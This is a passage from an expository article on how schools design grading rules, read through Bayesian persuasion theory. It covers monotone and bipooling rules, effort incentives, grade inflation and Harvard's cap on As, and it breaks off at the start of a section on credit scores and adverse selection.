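The school can also earn 0.925 with a lottery. It gives an A to everyone above 80 and to each student below 80 with probability 1/16. The students who win the lottery make up 5% of the class and average 40, like the students that the non-monotone rule moved up.

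| Rule | Payoff per student | Random? | Can a higher GPA hurt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact GPAs | 0.56 | No | No |
| No grades | 0.90 | No | No |
| A from 80 up | 0.92 | No | No |
| A from 0 to 2.5 and from 77.5 up | 0.925 | No | Yes |
| A from 80 up, and for 1 in 16 below | 0.925 | Yes | No |

Under the lottery, a better student always has at least as good a chance of the better grade. Economists call such rules stochastically monotone. Arieli and colleagues prove that when the state is continuous, some stochastically monotone rule is always optimal, and so is some rule without randomness. The designer therefore loses only when the rule must be both monotone and without randomness. A school that worries only about students losing marks on purpose could use the lottery, but it would give different grades to students with identical records. Kamenica and Lin found this same unfairness in rules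 that benefit from commitment.

Limiting the number of grades is different from requiring that a better record never earn a worse grade. The school's best unrestricted rule has only two grades, so a limit would not exclude it. A transcript with exact GPAs is monotone, even though it has no limit on its messages. Chen and colleagues report that the best rules often remain complicated in studies of limited messages. They also cite a result by Zhao and co-authors (2025) that a limit can eliminate almost all of a designer's payoff. To keep the two restrictions separate, Chen and colleagues compare monotone and unrestricted rules with the same number of grades in their main result.

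There are separate reasons to limit the number of grades. Chen and colleagues cite experiments by Hoong and Dreyfuss (2025), whose participants included loan specialists making decisions with help from AI. Participants did better with coarse categories than with more informative messages on a continuous scale. This is evidence for having few grades, but a school with few grades could still give a better record a worse grade.

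### Bipooling

The rule that gives As to both ends of the class is an example of bipooling. A bipooling rule divides the scale into consecutive intervals, and within each one it either reports abilities exactly, gives everyone the same message, or uses two messages. When it uses two, the ability ranges of the two groups overlap, either because the rule is random or because one group lies on both sides of the other. In the GPA example, the whole scale is one interval with two messages, and the A students lie on both sides of the B students.

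Arieli and colleagues prove that every posterior-mean problem with a continuous state has an optimal rule of this form. Andreas Kleiner, Benny Moldovanu and Philipp Strack independently reached the same characterisation in 2021. To see why two messages are enough, suppose a rule used three overlapping messages within an interval, with expected abilities of 30, 50 and 70. The school could send the middle message slightly less often and the outer two slightly more, or the reverse, while keeping the average the same. The payoff changes at a constant rate in either direction, so at least one direction does not reduce it. The school can keep going in that direction until one message disappears or the interval splits into separate ones. No narrower family of rules would be enough for every problem, because each bipooling pattern of expected abilities is the only optimum for some payoff curve.

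When GPAs are uniformly distributed, a simple cutoff fails because it always produces two groups whose average GPAs are exactly 50 points apart. The two companies' standards are only 40 points apart, so the school needs groups whose averages are closer together. If company 1 demanded 90 instead of 80, the cutoff at 80 would meet both standards exactly, and no rule could beat its payoff of 0.92.

Kolotilin and colleagues describe a way to implement bipooling. In the school example, the school would set one very easy test with a pass mark of 2.5 and one hard test with a pass mark of 77.5, and report only whether a student's two results agree. Students who pass both or fail both get an A.

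### When the constraint costs nothing

Dworczak and Martini use the term "affine-closed" for the payoff curves for which a monotone rule is always good enough. *Persuasion by Dimension Reduction* (2021) explains that, roughly, a curve is affine-closed if adding any straight line to it leaves at most one local maximum, not counting peaks at the two ends of the scale. Adding a line tilts the graph, and an S-shaped curve is affine-closed because it has at most one such peak however it is tilted. The payoff curve with the two companies is not affine-closed, because subtracting a line with a slope of 0.1 per 40 points leaves two equal peaks, at 40 and 80.

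If *V* passes the test, then for every continuous distribution of ability, some monotone rule is optimal. If *V* fails, no monotone rule is optimal for at least one distribution, but a particular school may still lose nothing by using one. For example, *V* also fails when company 1 demands 90, yet a cutoff is optimal if GPAs are uniformly distributed.

Mensch (2021), in *Monotone persuasion*, finds a condition that also covers designers who care about more than the expected state. If the receiver has only two actions, the designer loses nothing by following the rule as long as both sides gain more from the higher action when the state is higher. Mensch's 2016 working paper explains why by swapping students between grades. Suppose one grade leads to a job and includes some weak students, while another leads to rejection and includes some stronger ones. If the school swaps a few of them, the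 recruiter still hires the first group and rejects the second, even more willingly than before. Stronger students now hold the jobs, which both sides prefer.

With three possible outcomes, the same exchange can backfire. If the school with two employers moved an A from a student with a GPA of 2 to one with a GPA of 77, the B students' average would fall below 40 and company 2 would stop hiring them. Mensch's result also allows a random grade for students exactly at the boundary. Without random grades, the school in the first hiring example would place only half as many students.

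### When ability comes in steps

The hiring example shows that a school can lose by never giving a better record a worse grade, even with an S-shaped payoff curve, if there are only a few levels of ability. A cutoff then has to fall between two levels, and the pool above it may be too strong or too weak. Without the restriction, the best rule is upper censorship with a lottery at the cutoff, which randomly puts some students at the cutoff level into the pool.

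In the class where a third of students have ability 40, a third 60 and a third 80, suppose recruiters hire anyone whose expected ability is at least 65. The 60s and 80s together average 70, so the school can give some of the 40s the same grade and still get everyone with that grade hired. If it chooses 40% of the 40s at random, the average is exactly 65 and the school places 80% of the class. Without the lottery, it has to leave out all the 40s and places two thirds.

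Kolotilin and colleagues prove that when the state is discrete and *V* is S-shaped, the best monotone rule is upper censorship with the same cutoff level as the best unrestricted rule. Under the monotone rule, students at that level are either all in the pool or all out of it.

Their proof first rules out every monotone pattern except full disclosure and no disclosure. Suppose the school pools the 40s with the 60s but reports the 80s separately. If pooling the 40s with the 60s helps the school, the curve must already be concave by 60, because pooling two abilities on the convex part always makes the school worse off. Everything above 60 is then on the concave part, where pooling helps, so the school would do better by adding the 80s. If pooling the 40s with the 60s does not help, the school should separate them. So either no disclosure or full disclosure is at least as good as the original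 pattern, and the proof shows that one of them is strictly better.

The second step locates the cutoff by starting with everyone in the pool and gradually removing students, weakest first, including fractions of a level. For an S-shaped curve, the school's payoff rises to a single peak and then falls. If the peak comes when the school has removed 60% of the 40s, the best rule without a lottery must remove either none of the 40s or all of them.

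A school that is only barred from randomizing might still choose a non-monotone rule. Kolotilin and colleagues construct a case with two nearly identical low levels of ability, which can be illustrated with a class of six. Three students have ability 100, two have ability 0 and one has ability 1, and recruiters require an expected ability of at least 60. The best monotone rule pools the student with ability 1 with the top three and places four students. If the school instead pools the two 0s with the three 100s, the group averages exactly 60, so five find jobs and only the student with ability 1 fails. The school needs to leave out one of the three weak students, and it hardly matters which, so it can use the slight difference in ability to choose one without randomizing.

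### When the payoff curve has two humps

The other case that Kolotilin and colleagues solve has a continuous state and an M-shaped *V*, which is concave at low expected abilities, convex in the middle and concave at the top. A school has such a curve if many recruiters accept almost anyone, many others want excellent students, and few are in between. Since concave stretches favour pooling and convex ones favour separation, the best monotone rule pools the weakest students, pools the strongest, and reports exact ability only in a middle interval, if at all.

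How much the school reveals about students in the middle depends on the distribution of ability. If most students are in the middle, the school reveals ability within an interval there and pools the students below it and those above it separately. As more students move towards the extremes, the averages of the two pools move apart and the interval between them shrinks to a single point, leaving a cutoff rule. With still more weight at the extremes, it can be best to reveal nothing.

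The tangent rule for upper censorship now applies at each end of a revealed interval, with the tangent taken at the mean of the adjacent pool. Under a cutoff rule, a student at the cutoff must be worth the same in either pool, so the tangents at the two pools' means cross at the cutoff.

Arieli and colleagues' results show when a monotone rule falls short on an M-shaped curve. The test uses the straight line that touches both humps from above, and a cutoff that puts the lower group's average at the first point of contact. If the upper group's average is then beyond the second point, it is higher than it needs to be, and the school would gain by bipooling. This happened with the two companies, although their curve has steps instead of smooth humps. The lower group averaged 40, as required, and the upper group averaged 90 when 80 was enough. Kolotilin and colleagues prove that in this situation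 the best monotone rule is either a cutoff or no disclosure, and that it is strictly worse than bipooling.

A small change to the example makes silence the best monotone rule. Suppose company 2 gives anyone it hires with an expected GPA of 50 or more a slightly better job, worth 0.922 to the school. The school now gets 0.922 from silence. It still gets 0.92 from the cutoff at 80, because the B students average only 40, and 0.925 from bipooling. The monotonicity constraint therefore lowers the school's payoff by only 0.003, which is all the school could have gained from grading.

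Kolotilin and colleagues apply both results to a government that decides which media outlets to allow. Each outlet endorses the government if its quality is above the outlet's own threshold, and citizens differ in the quality they demand before they support it. Banning an outlet removes its threshold, so the government can achieve every outcome that a monotone rule can, and no others. This constraint comes from the government's tools, not from fairness or law. If most citizens are moderates, the government allows the supportive outlets and bans the demanding ones, even when there are only a few outlets. If society is polarised and quality varies widely enough, it allows one moderate outlet or none. It bans the most supportive outlets as well because its existing supporters might desert it if they learned that even a friendly outlet had refused to endorse it.

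### Why the usual methods stop working

Without the monotone constraint, a posterior-mean problem is a linear program. The designer chooses how often each expected ability arises, and the payoff is the average of *V* weighted by those frequencies. The designer can mix any two feasible rules by tossing a coin to choose between them. The feasible set is therefore convex, some optimum lies at one of its corners, and tests such as the straight line above can prove that a rule is optimal.

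Mixing two monotone rules does not give a monotone rule. If a school tosses a separate coin for each student to choose between cutoffs of 60 and 80, the grade of a student with a GPA of 70 depends on the coin toss. With a finite number of ability levels, the monotone rules are separate options that cannot be blended into one another. The test with the line cannot certify the best of them, because its upper bound may be higher than any monotone rule can reach. Kolotilin and colleagues therefore prove their theorems by direct comparison, showing that any monotone rule outside the stated family does worse than some rule inside it.

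### How large the loss can be

Chen and colleagues find the largest possible loss from requiring a monotone rule when ability is continuous and payoffs are never negative. For any payoff curve and any distribution of ability, a monotone rule can secure at least half of the best payoff from an unrestricted rule with the same number of grades.

The proof converts the best bipooling rule into a monotone one. Wherever the bipooling rule uses two grades in an interval, one of them yields at least half of the payoff from that interval, and the school keeps that grade. It replaces the students who received it with an unbroken group that has the same average and starts from one end of the interval. The new group is at least as large as the old one. For a given low average, the largest possible group is everyone below some cutoff, because including all the weakest students leaves room for the most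 students above the average. Everyone else in the interval gets the other grade, which yields at least zero. In the GPA example, the B grade yields more in total, and the group that starts from the bottom and averages 40 runs from 0 to 80. The conversion therefore produces the best monotone rule in this example, which yields 99.5% of the unrestricted payoff.

A loss of nearly half requires a much stranger school. In an example adapted from Chen and colleagues' worst case, a class of 100 has 49 students with ability 0, 49 with ability 100 and two with ability 50. The school earns 1 for each student whose expected ability is exactly 1.96 or exactly 98.04, and nothing for the others. An unrestricted rule can earn the full 100 by giving each message to one middle student and sending about 1% of the students at each extreme the other extreme's message. A monotone rule cannot mix the extremes this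 way, so it has to adjust the averages with the middle students. Raising the average of all 49 weak students to 1.96 uses both middle students, leaving none for the strong students. However the school divides the two, it earns at most 51, even if it can randomly split students of the same ability between neighbouring grades.

When ability is uniform, the guarantee rises to two thirds. Suppose that ability is uniform on [0,1] and the school earns 1 only if a student's expected ability is exactly 1/3 or exactly 2/3. One optimal rule earns 1 by giving one grade to abilities from 1/12 to 7/12, which average 1/3, and another to everyone else, who average 2/3. Under a monotone rule, a grade earns something only if its interval is centred on 1/3 or 2/3. Either interval can extend at most 1/3 in each direction without leaving the scale, so it covers at most two thirds of the class. If the school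 uses both, they must not overlap, so their half-lengths add up to at most 1/3, the distance between their centres. Their total length is then at most 2/3, so a monotone rule earns at most 2/3, however many grades it uses.

If *V* takes only the values 0 and 1, a monotone rule can meet the two-thirds guarantee with the same number of grades as the unrestricted rule, provided there are at least four. For other payoff curves, Chen and colleagues' proof replaces two overlapping grades with three separate ones, so the resulting rule may use one and a half times as many. It is not known whether the extra grades are necessary. If *V* is convex, concave or S-shaped, a monotone rule loses nothing even with a fixed number of grades.

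These guarantees apply to the whole payoff, not to the gain from disclosure, so a school that does well without grades can keep most of its payoff and still lose all the benefit of grading. They also require ability to be continuous, or at least that the school can split a level at random. Suppose that 5% of students are skilled, the rest are not, and a recruiter hires anyone with at least a 10% chance of being skilled. With a lottery, the school places half of its students. Without one, it places only the skilled 5% and loses nine tenths of its payoff. A finer record would help, because the school could then rank the unskilled students by exam score and put the best of them above a cutoff instead of drawing lots.

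The guarantee also weakens when a record has several parts, such as marks in mathematics and in writing. Each grade must then cover a convex set of records instead of an interval, meaning that any record on the straight line between two records with the same grade gets that grade too. Chen and colleagues show that with *m* subjects such rules can always secure 1/(*m* + 1) of the unrestricted payoff, which is a third with two subjects, and that no better guarantee exists. If each grade must instead be a box, with a minimum and a maximum mark in each subject, there is no general guarantee. A guarantee does exist when records are uniformly distributed, but it shrinks exponentially as the number of subjects grows.

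### Finding the best monotone rule

The constraint makes the best rule simpler to describe but harder to find. Chen and colleagues prove that computing the best monotone rule exactly is NP-hard, even when ability is uniform and *V* takes only the values 0 and 1. So no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false.

They show this by turning a known hard problem into a grading problem. The known problem is to decide whether a list of whole numbers can be made to add up to zero by putting a plus or a minus in front of each, as in 1 + 2 − 3. In the grading version, the school earns 1 only at certain expected abilities, most of which come in close pairs, one pair for each number. To earn the full payoff, every grade must be an interval centred on one of these points, and each interval must start where the last one ended. Choosing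 the upper or lower point of a pair corresponds to choosing a plus or a minus, and the intervals fill the scale exactly only if the signed numbers add up to zero.

A rule that secures half of the unrestricted payoff, up to a small error, is much easier to compute. The best bipooling rule can be approximated in polynomial time if *V* has finitely many jumps and a bounded slope between them. The conversion described above then needs only one cutoff for each interval with two messages, which a computer can find by binary search.

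The hardness result matters little for an ordinary school, because the difficult cases need cutoffs much finer than whole marks. With whole marks from 0 to 100, a grade could cover only 5,151 possible ranges, and the payoff from each range does not depend on how the school grades everyone else. A computer can therefore work up the scale one mark at a time. To find the best way to grade everyone with a mark up to 70, it tries each range ending at 70, adds that range's payoff to the best payoff already computed for everyone below it, and keeps the highest total. At 100, it has the exact best monotone rule.

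## Grades that must also make students work

The examples so far took students' abilities as given. But how much students learn depends partly on how hard they work, which depends on what a good grade is worth and how easily they could get one without trying. Neither the school nor the recruiter can see effort, so the grading rule has to make effort worthwhile, a problem economists call moral hazard. This limits how many weak students a school can give an A along with strong ones, because students who expect an A anyway have little reason to study.

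### The hiring example with effort

*Bayesian Persuasion and Moral Hazard* (Boleslavsky and Kim, 2018) adds effort to the hiring example. Each student sees the grading policy and then decides whether to work. A student who works becomes skilled with probability 3/10, and one who shirks is always unskilled. A job is worth 1 to the student.

Suppose the school gives an A to every skilled student and to each unskilled one with probability *x*, and that an A leads to a job. Working raises a student's chance of an A from *x* to 0.3 + 0.7*x*, a gain of 0.3(1 − *x*). Boleslavsky and Kim assume that the effort is worthwhile to a student only if this gain is at least 1/5. Under the school's original rule, *x* is 3/7 and the gain is about 0.17, so students would shirk, and the recruiter would foresee this and hire nobody. The school therefore has to lower *x* to 1/3, which raises the gain to 0.3 ×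 2/3 = 1/5.

With *x* at 1/3, the school places 0.3 + 0.7 × 1/3 = 8/15 of its students, down from 3/5. A student with an A is skilled with probability 0.3 ÷ 8/15 = 9/16, so the recruiter, previously indifferent, now strictly prefers to hire. The recruiter's decision is now right for about 77% of students, up from 70%.

Recruiters gain because they can't see effort. If they could, they would reject shirkers whatever their grades. Students would then work even under the looser rule, and the school could go back to giving As to 3/7 of the unskilled. Boleslavsky and Kim also find that the receiver sometimes prefers not to observe effort. Observing it would make people work harder, but the designer would respond with less informative messages.

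For a general effort cost *c*, the largest share the school can allow is 1 − *c*/0.3. If *c* is below about 0.17, the original rule already motivates students, so the school can keep it. If *c* is above 0.3, even exact grades cannot make work worthwhile. The rule motivates students only if the recruiter expects them to work. A recruiter who expected them to shirk would attribute every A to luck, so students would have no reason to work.

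### Which grades reward effort

A grade rewards effort only if skilled students are more likely to get it than unskilled ones. We can calculate this difference from the recruiter's posterior. Suppose a student who works becomes skilled with probability *p*, and a grade leaves the recruiter with belief *μ* that the student is skilled. The chance that a skilled student gets this grade, minus the chance that an unskilled one does, equals the grade's overall frequency times (*μ* − *p*)/(*p*(1 − *p*)). For the A above, this is 8/15 × (9/16 − 3/10)/0.21 = 2/3. Effort raises the chance of skill by 3/10, so the reward for effort is 2/3 × 3/10, which is again 1/5.

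The school's payoff and the reward for effort are thus averages over posteriors. Boleslavsky and Kim use this to extend concavification. The designer still searches over posteriors that average to the prior, but these must now also provide enough reward for effort. The designer may therefore need one more message than there are states, whereas without moral hazard it never needs more messages than states. Disclosing nothing is also no longer best for a school with a concave payoff curve, because its students would not work.

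Exact grades give the strongest incentive to work when there are two levels of ability, but not always when there are more. Suppose a student who works is equally likely to reach an ability of 40, 60 or 80, a student who shirks stays at 40, and recruiters hire anyone whose expected ability is at least 65. Under exact grades, only students at 80 find jobs, so working raises the chance of a job from zero to one third. If the school gives students at 60 and 80 the same grade, their average ability is 70 and they all find jobs, so working raises the chance from zero to two thirds. A coarser scale can therefore improve both placement and effort.

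### Why better results must earn better grades

Some of the rules in the previous section gave an A to a student with a very low mark and a B to one with a much higher mark. Onuchic and Ray (2023), in *Conveying value via categories*, show that such rules cannot work when students choose how much to learn. If a lower mark earned a better grade, able students would aim for the lower mark and do less work.

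The argument relies on learning being easier for abler students. Suppose a weaker student finds a higher grade worth the extra study it requires. An abler student gains just as much from the grade and finds the studying easier, so will want it too. Abler students therefore learn at least as much as weaker ones, and each grade covers an unbroken range of abilities. The school cannot avoid this monotonicity, which could reduce its payoff by up to half when ability was fixed.

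### When the designer and the market weigh quality differently

To find the best monotone rule for such a school, Onuchic and Ray first solve a more abstract problem. A designer sells an object of uncertain quality to a receiver who pays its expected quality. The receiver calculates expected quality using a distribution *R*, while the designer averages the resulting prices using another distribution, *S*. The designer and receiver may disagree about how common each quality is, or *S* may reflect how much the designer cares about each quality. If *S* and *R* are the same, every rule yields the same average price.

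Their solution uses the function *H* = *S*∘*R*⁻¹, where *H*(*z*) is the weight that *S* gives to the bottom share *z* of objects according to *R*. For example, if the bottom half by *R* gets only a tenth of the weight in *S*, then *H*(½) = 0.1.

When the designer pools a range of qualities, the receiver pays the same price for all of them. This affects the designer's payoff as if the designer's weight were spread across that range in the proportions given by *R*. On the graph, pooling replaces that stretch of *H* with a straight line between its endpoints. The designer wants the resulting curve to be as low as possible, because a lower curve puts less weight on low qualities. The lowest available curve is the lower convex envelope of *H*, the largest convex function that never rises above *H*. The best monotone rule pools wherever *H* lies above this envelope and reports the exact quality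 where the two coincide.

An earlier draft of *Conveying Value Via Categories* (Onuchic and Ray, 2020) gives an example in which *R* is uniform on [0,1] and *S* is uniform on the narrow interval from 3/4 − *ε* to 3/4 + *ε*. If the designer pools everything, the receiver always pays 1/2. If the designer reveals quality, the designer expects the receiver to pay 3/4 on average. The designer can do better with two pools, divided at 3/4 − *ε*. The designer expects the object to be in the upper pool, for which the receiver pays the midpoint between 3/4 − *ε* and 1. This is 7/8 − *ε*/2, or nearly 7/8 when *ε* is small.

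The graph gives the same answer. Both *H* and the envelope are zero up to 3/4 − *ε*. *H* then climbs steeply to 1 and stays there, while the envelope rises in a straight line to 1 at the right-hand end. *H* lies above the envelope everywhere in between, so the designer pools the whole upper range. Below 3/4 − *ε* the designer's choice doesn't matter, because *S* puts no weight there.

Pooling everything is best if, for every quality level, *S* puts at least as much weight below that level as *R* does. The designer is then more pessimistic than the receiver and gains nothing by informing them. Full separation requires more than the reverse of this condition. *H* must be convex, so the ratio of the designer's weight to the receiver's must rise with quality throughout. In this sense, pooling is the more common result. If the designer and receiver swapped distributions, any quality that was separate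 before could be pooled at no loss, but for almost all pairs of distributions, some qualities belong in a pool both before and after the swap.

### A school that maximises tuition

Onuchic and Ray then show that a school's grading problem takes this form even when everyone agrees about the distribution of ability. In their model, employers pay graduates their expected ability plus an amount *λ* for each unit of learning. The effort of learning one unit is *c*(*a*) for a student of ability *a*, which is lower for abler students but always above *λ*. Since the extra pay for learning never makes up for the effort, students study only to get a grade that makes employers think they are able.

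The grade boundaries determine how much students learn, because a student exactly at a boundary must be indifferent between the two grades. Suppose ability is uniform on [0,1], *c*(*a*) is 1/*a*, *λ* is 1/2, and the school wants the top half to pass. Passing raises employers' estimate of a student's ability from 1/4 to 3/4. For the student at the boundary, each unit of learning has an effort cost of 2 and raises wages by 1/2, so the net cost is 1.5. The pass mark must therefore require 1/3 of a unit, which makes this student's total net cost equal to the 0.5 gain from passing. If it required less, some students below the boundary would also pass, and employers would infer a lower average ability from a pass.

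Students learn their own ability only after they enrol, so families decide what to pay on the basis of what they expect. The school charges everyone the same tuition, which means that the least optimistic family it admits determines the price. Call this family's distribution of ability *R*₀, and let *σ* be the fraction of effort costs that families take into account when they choose a school. Onuchic and Ray prove that the school should act as though its own distribution were

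*S*(*a*) = *R*₀(*a*) + ∫ (*σc*(*x*) − *λ*)/(*c*(*a*) − *λ*) d*R*₀(*x*),

where the integral covers all abilities *x* above *a*. (*S* may jump at the lowest ability, and it need not be a true probability distribution.) The integral covers everyone above *a* because a more demanding boundary at *a* also adds to the learning required for every higher grade. If effort costs matter more to families than the wage return on learning, the integral is positive. *S* then puts more weight on low abilities, which favours pooling. If the return on learning matters more, the integral is negative and favours finer grades.

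Giving everyone the same grade is best if *σc*(*x*) − *λ*, added up over all abilities above *a* using *R*₀, is at least zero for every *a*. The condition holds if employers put no value on learning, if families count the full cost of effort, or if the least optimistic family is certain that its child will be the weakest. Students then learn nothing at school. For a family that counts the full cost, studying for grades takes effort, but one student's gain in reputation is another's loss. In the hiring example, by contrast, a student who did not work had no skill to offer.

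In another case, families ignore effort costs, ability is uniformly distributed, *c*(*a*) is 1/*a*, and *R*₀(*a*) = √*a*, so the least optimistic family expects an ability of 1/3 when the true average is 1/2. If *λ* is 1/2 or less, the school gives everyone the same grade. If *λ* is 0.75, it pools the bottom 81% of students and grades the rest exactly, which is the opposite of upper censorship. The pool grows again as *λ* approaches 1, so a higher return on learning does not always lead to finer grades.

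The model assumes that a student's ability and effort fully determine the result, leaving no role for luck, and that the school's payoff is linear in what employers expect. *Signaling with Commitment* (Boleslavsky and Shadmehr, 2023) studies a related problem in which the grade itself carries a cost, such as the effort needed to earn it or a professor's reluctance to give an undeserved A. In that problem, concavification no longer gives the designer's best payoff.

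### Students who care about rank

Students may also work for status within the class, regardless of what recruiters think. Dubey and Geanakoplos (2010) find in *Grading exams* that such students often work hardest under broad grades, because exact scores can make the ranking too predictable.

In an example with two students, the strong student scores between 80 and 100 after working and in the 70s after shirking. The weak student scores in the 50s after working and in the 40s after shirking. Each gets a payoff of 1 for having the better grade, −1 for having the worse one and 0 for a tie. If grades are exact scores, the strong student always comes first, so neither student has any reason to work.

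Now suppose that 90 and above is an A, 50 to 89 is a B, and anything lower is a C. If the strong student works and their scores are evenly spread, they get an A half the time and a B otherwise. The weak student can then work to get a B and tie half the time, instead of always coming second. If the weak student works, the strong student comes first half the time by working, instead of always tying. Each therefore gains half a point from working when the other works. If the school lowered the A boundary to 80, the strong student would gain a whole point from working, but the weak one would gain nothing because a strong student who works would always come first.

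Dubey and Geanakoplos prove that when abilities differ widely, the best absolute scale is always coarse and gives fewer As than there are top-quality students, as in this class. *Grading exams* also shows that an absolute scale motivates students better than a curve if their scores are independent. In the class of two, a curve with one A and one B would always give the strong student the A. Independence matters because a curve corrects for an unexpectedly hard exam that lowers everyone's score, while an absolute scale does not.

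### Schools that compete through teaching

Schools also affect what students learn, through the teachers they hire and the money they spend. Boleslavsky and Cotton (2015) study how grading policy affects this investment in *Grading Standards and Education Quality*. In their model, two schools each have one graduate, and a recruiter with one job hires whichever graduate seems more likely to have high ability. The schools first invest in quality, which the recruiter can see, and then choose their grading policies.

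A simple case follows from the formulas in the working-paper version, Boleslavsky and Cotton's *Grade Inflation and Education Quality* (2012). Suppose it costs either school *q*² to make its graduate able with probability *q*. Under exact grades, producing an able graduate instead of a weak one turns a loss into a tie or a tie into a win, so each percentage point added to *q* raises the school's chance of placing its graduate by half a point. Both schools therefore choose *q* = 1/4, and the recruiter hires an able graduate 44% of the time.

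If the schools can choose their own grades, both choose *q* = 1/2 and grade so that the recruiter's posterior that a graduate is able is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A school with lower quality than its rival could copy the rival's grades only part of the time and would have to reveal the rest of its graduates as weak. Each extra point of quality now raises a school's chance of placing its graduate by a full point. The recruiter hires an able graduate 67% of the time, even though these grades are less informative than exact ones. Exact grades would raise this to 75% if the schools kept investing as much, but the schools would invest less.

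The recruiter's gain depends on the two schools having similar costs and on whose effort produces learning. In an extension with hidden student effort, Boleslavsky and Cotton find that if learning depends only on how hard students work, inexact grades reduce both effort and the recruiter's payoff. Recruiters can see a school's investment and give it credit, but they can't see a student's effort, so working harder helps the student only by raising the chance of a good grade.

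### Grade inflation and later outcomes

The average grade in American high schools has risen by 0.48 grade points since the mid-1980s, and college grades have risen nearly as much, according to Piedmont Exedra's *There are 2 types of grade inflation* (2026). *New study*, from the Badger Institute, a think tank, reports that high-school test scores did not keep pace, which suggests that standards fell. At Harvard, the share of grades that were As rose from 24% in 2005 to 60% in 2025 (Morrill, *Degrading the Grade*, 2026).

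The evidence broadly suggests that easy grades weaken students' incentive to work. Morrill cites a 2010 study by Babcock that compared classes in the same course with the same instructor and found that students studied about half as much when the class expected an A as when it expected a C. The MBA students who hid their grades from recruiters worked only slightly less, so students evidently have reasons to work besides what employers will see.

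Denning and co-authors (2026) followed students from the Los Angeles school district and from all public high schools in Maryland. Students who had faced lower grading standards earned slightly less once they started work, Piedmont Exedra reports. The study distinguishes a general rise in grades, which changes the incentive to learn, from leniency at the pass mark, which changes who suffers the consequences of failing a course. It did not cover universities, but the researchers expect many of the same mechanisms to apply there, according to Badger Institute.

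Other results are mixed. In a 2024 study by Gershenson and co-authors, students of stricter teachers did better in later mathematics courses. But McKenzie and Allensworth (2025) compared equally effective teachers and found that lenient grading slightly improved later outcomes. Morrill takes the two results to suggest that the best standard is neither the loosest nor the harshest. Alternatively, strict graders may tend to be better teachers, and their students may do well for that reason rather than because of the grades. None of these studies tests Boleslavsky and Cotton's argument that schools invest more when they can inflate grades.

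### Caps on the number of As

In May 2026, Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences voted 458 to 201 to limit As to 20% of the undergraduates in a course plus four more students, as Harvard FAS reports in *Faculty decisively approve grading changes*. The limit starts in fall 2027 and does not apply to A-minuses. A class of 20 can have eight As and a class of 80 can have 20, according to GBH's *Harvard limits number of students who get A grades* (2026). In a class of five or fewer, the limit has no effect. Harvard FAS's *FAS Faculty Meeting (March 3, 2026)* (2026) reports that the proposal's backers expected As to fall to about 35% of grades.

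A cap on As can increase effort if it is neither too loose nor too tight. Suppose the school in the hiring example gives As to skilled students first and can give them to only a limited share of the class. Any cap between 20% and 53% makes working worth its cost of 1/5. Above 53%, too many unskilled students get As for working to be worthwhile. Below 20%, too many skilled students miss out.

When a cap binds, it also works like a curve, since one student's A can prevent another from getting one. In Dubey and Geanakoplos's model, this is a drawback if scores are independent, though having fewer As than strong students is an advantage. Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Faculty Approve a Cap on A Grades* reports that the faculty also voted, 498 to 157, to award internal honours by average percentile rank instead of grade point average. Percentile ranks separate students more finely than letter grades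 do, so under the same model, they may do little to motivate students whose place in the ranking is already secure.

An older limit, at Wellesley College, capped the average grade in introductory and intermediate courses at a B+. According to a 2014 study that Morrill cites, departments that had graded generously complied, but they lost enrolments and their teaching evaluations fell. A department that tightened its grading on its own would presumably face the same losses, which is a reason to impose a limit on all departments at once.

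### Different graders for the same course

In practice, a school's grading rule combines many instructors' rules. Morrill found that in one section of an introductory microeconomics course at North Carolina State University in spring 2025, 17% of students received As, compared with 80% in another section. The students may have differed somewhat between sections, but it is hard to believe that this explains such a large gap.

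The hiring example shows the damage this can do. Take two sections of 100 students, each with 30 skilled students. The strict section gives 17 As, all to skilled students, and the lenient one gives 80, to its 30 skilled students and 50 others. A recruiter who cannot tell the sections apart faces 97 A students, of whom 47 are skilled. This is just under half, so the recruiter hires nobody. If both sections had used a common standard that gave the same number of As, with skilled students first, the As would have gone to all 60 skilled students and 37 others. Then 62% of A students would have been skilled, and all of them would have found jobs.

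Students would also have too little reason to work. Even if every A led to a job, working would raise a student's chance of getting a job by 17 percentage points in the strict section and 9 in the lenient one. Both gains are below the effort cost, which is equivalent to 20 points. Under the common standard, the gain would be 22 points.

Morrill models why instructors grade to different standards even if they all know the best one. Lenient grading brings better evaluations and larger classes, and some instructors want larger classes while others would rather avoid them. Careful grading also takes effort, and Morrill assumes that it takes the least when nearly everyone or nearly no one gets an A. In the model, each instructor's distance from the best standard equals their private incentive to be lenient or harsh, divided by how much they care about grading properly after allowing for the effort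 it takes.

If the harm to students grows with the square of this distance, the average harm is proportional to the squared error in the department's average plus the variance across sections. A department with the right overall share of As can therefore still serve its students badly if that share varies widely across sections.

Morrill proposes that department heads penalise instructors for straying from the department's average. If the penalty is quadratic and instructors care equally about grading properly, they all move the same fraction of the way towards the average. For example, a penalty that halves the distances would move sections with 20% and 80% As to 35% and 65%. The average would stay at 50%, so the penalty would not reduce grade inflation, but the harm from variance would fall by three quarters. The department head would not need to know the best standard. However, the penalty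 has to be mild for small deviations, because otherwise instructors may all settle on the same arbitrary standard, even an A for everyone.

Publishing each instructor's grades to students should have the opposite effect in this model, because it makes enrolment more sensitive to leniency. Instructors who want more students then become more lenient, and those who want fewer become stricter. When Cornell University posted median grades online, students moved into leniently graded courses, which accounted for about 45% of the rise in grades that followed. But the study that Morrill cites found no response from instructors, so it supports only the prediction about students. Occidental College instead sent instructors reports comparing their grades with their colleagues'. Grades rose in low-grading courses relative to the others and did not change in high-grading courses, so the reports narrowed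 the differences without lowering the average.

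## Credit scores and what lenders should be told

A lender reads a credit score much as a recruiter reads a grade, but the lender's response also changes who applies. Safe borrowers usually have better alternatives to an expensive loan, so they leave first when interest rates rise. The remaining borrowers are riskier, which pushes rates up again. Because of this adverse selection, a more informative score can reduce the number of people who get loans.

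### How a score can shrink the market

*Optimal Credit Scores Under Adverse Selection* (Immorlica, Sztutman and Townsend, 2022) gives an example with three equally common types of borrower. Each borrower promises to repay $1 in the future, and competing lenders buy that promise today. A lower price means a higher interest rate. Lenders cannot see a borrower's type, and competition makes them pay the average value of the promises they buy.

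| Borrower | Value of the promise to lenders | Lowest price the borrower accepts | Gain from a loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Middle | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| High | 0.84 | 0.36 | 0.48 |

Without a score, the average promise is worth 0.42. Even the high type accepts that price, so everyone borrows and the average gain is 0.20.

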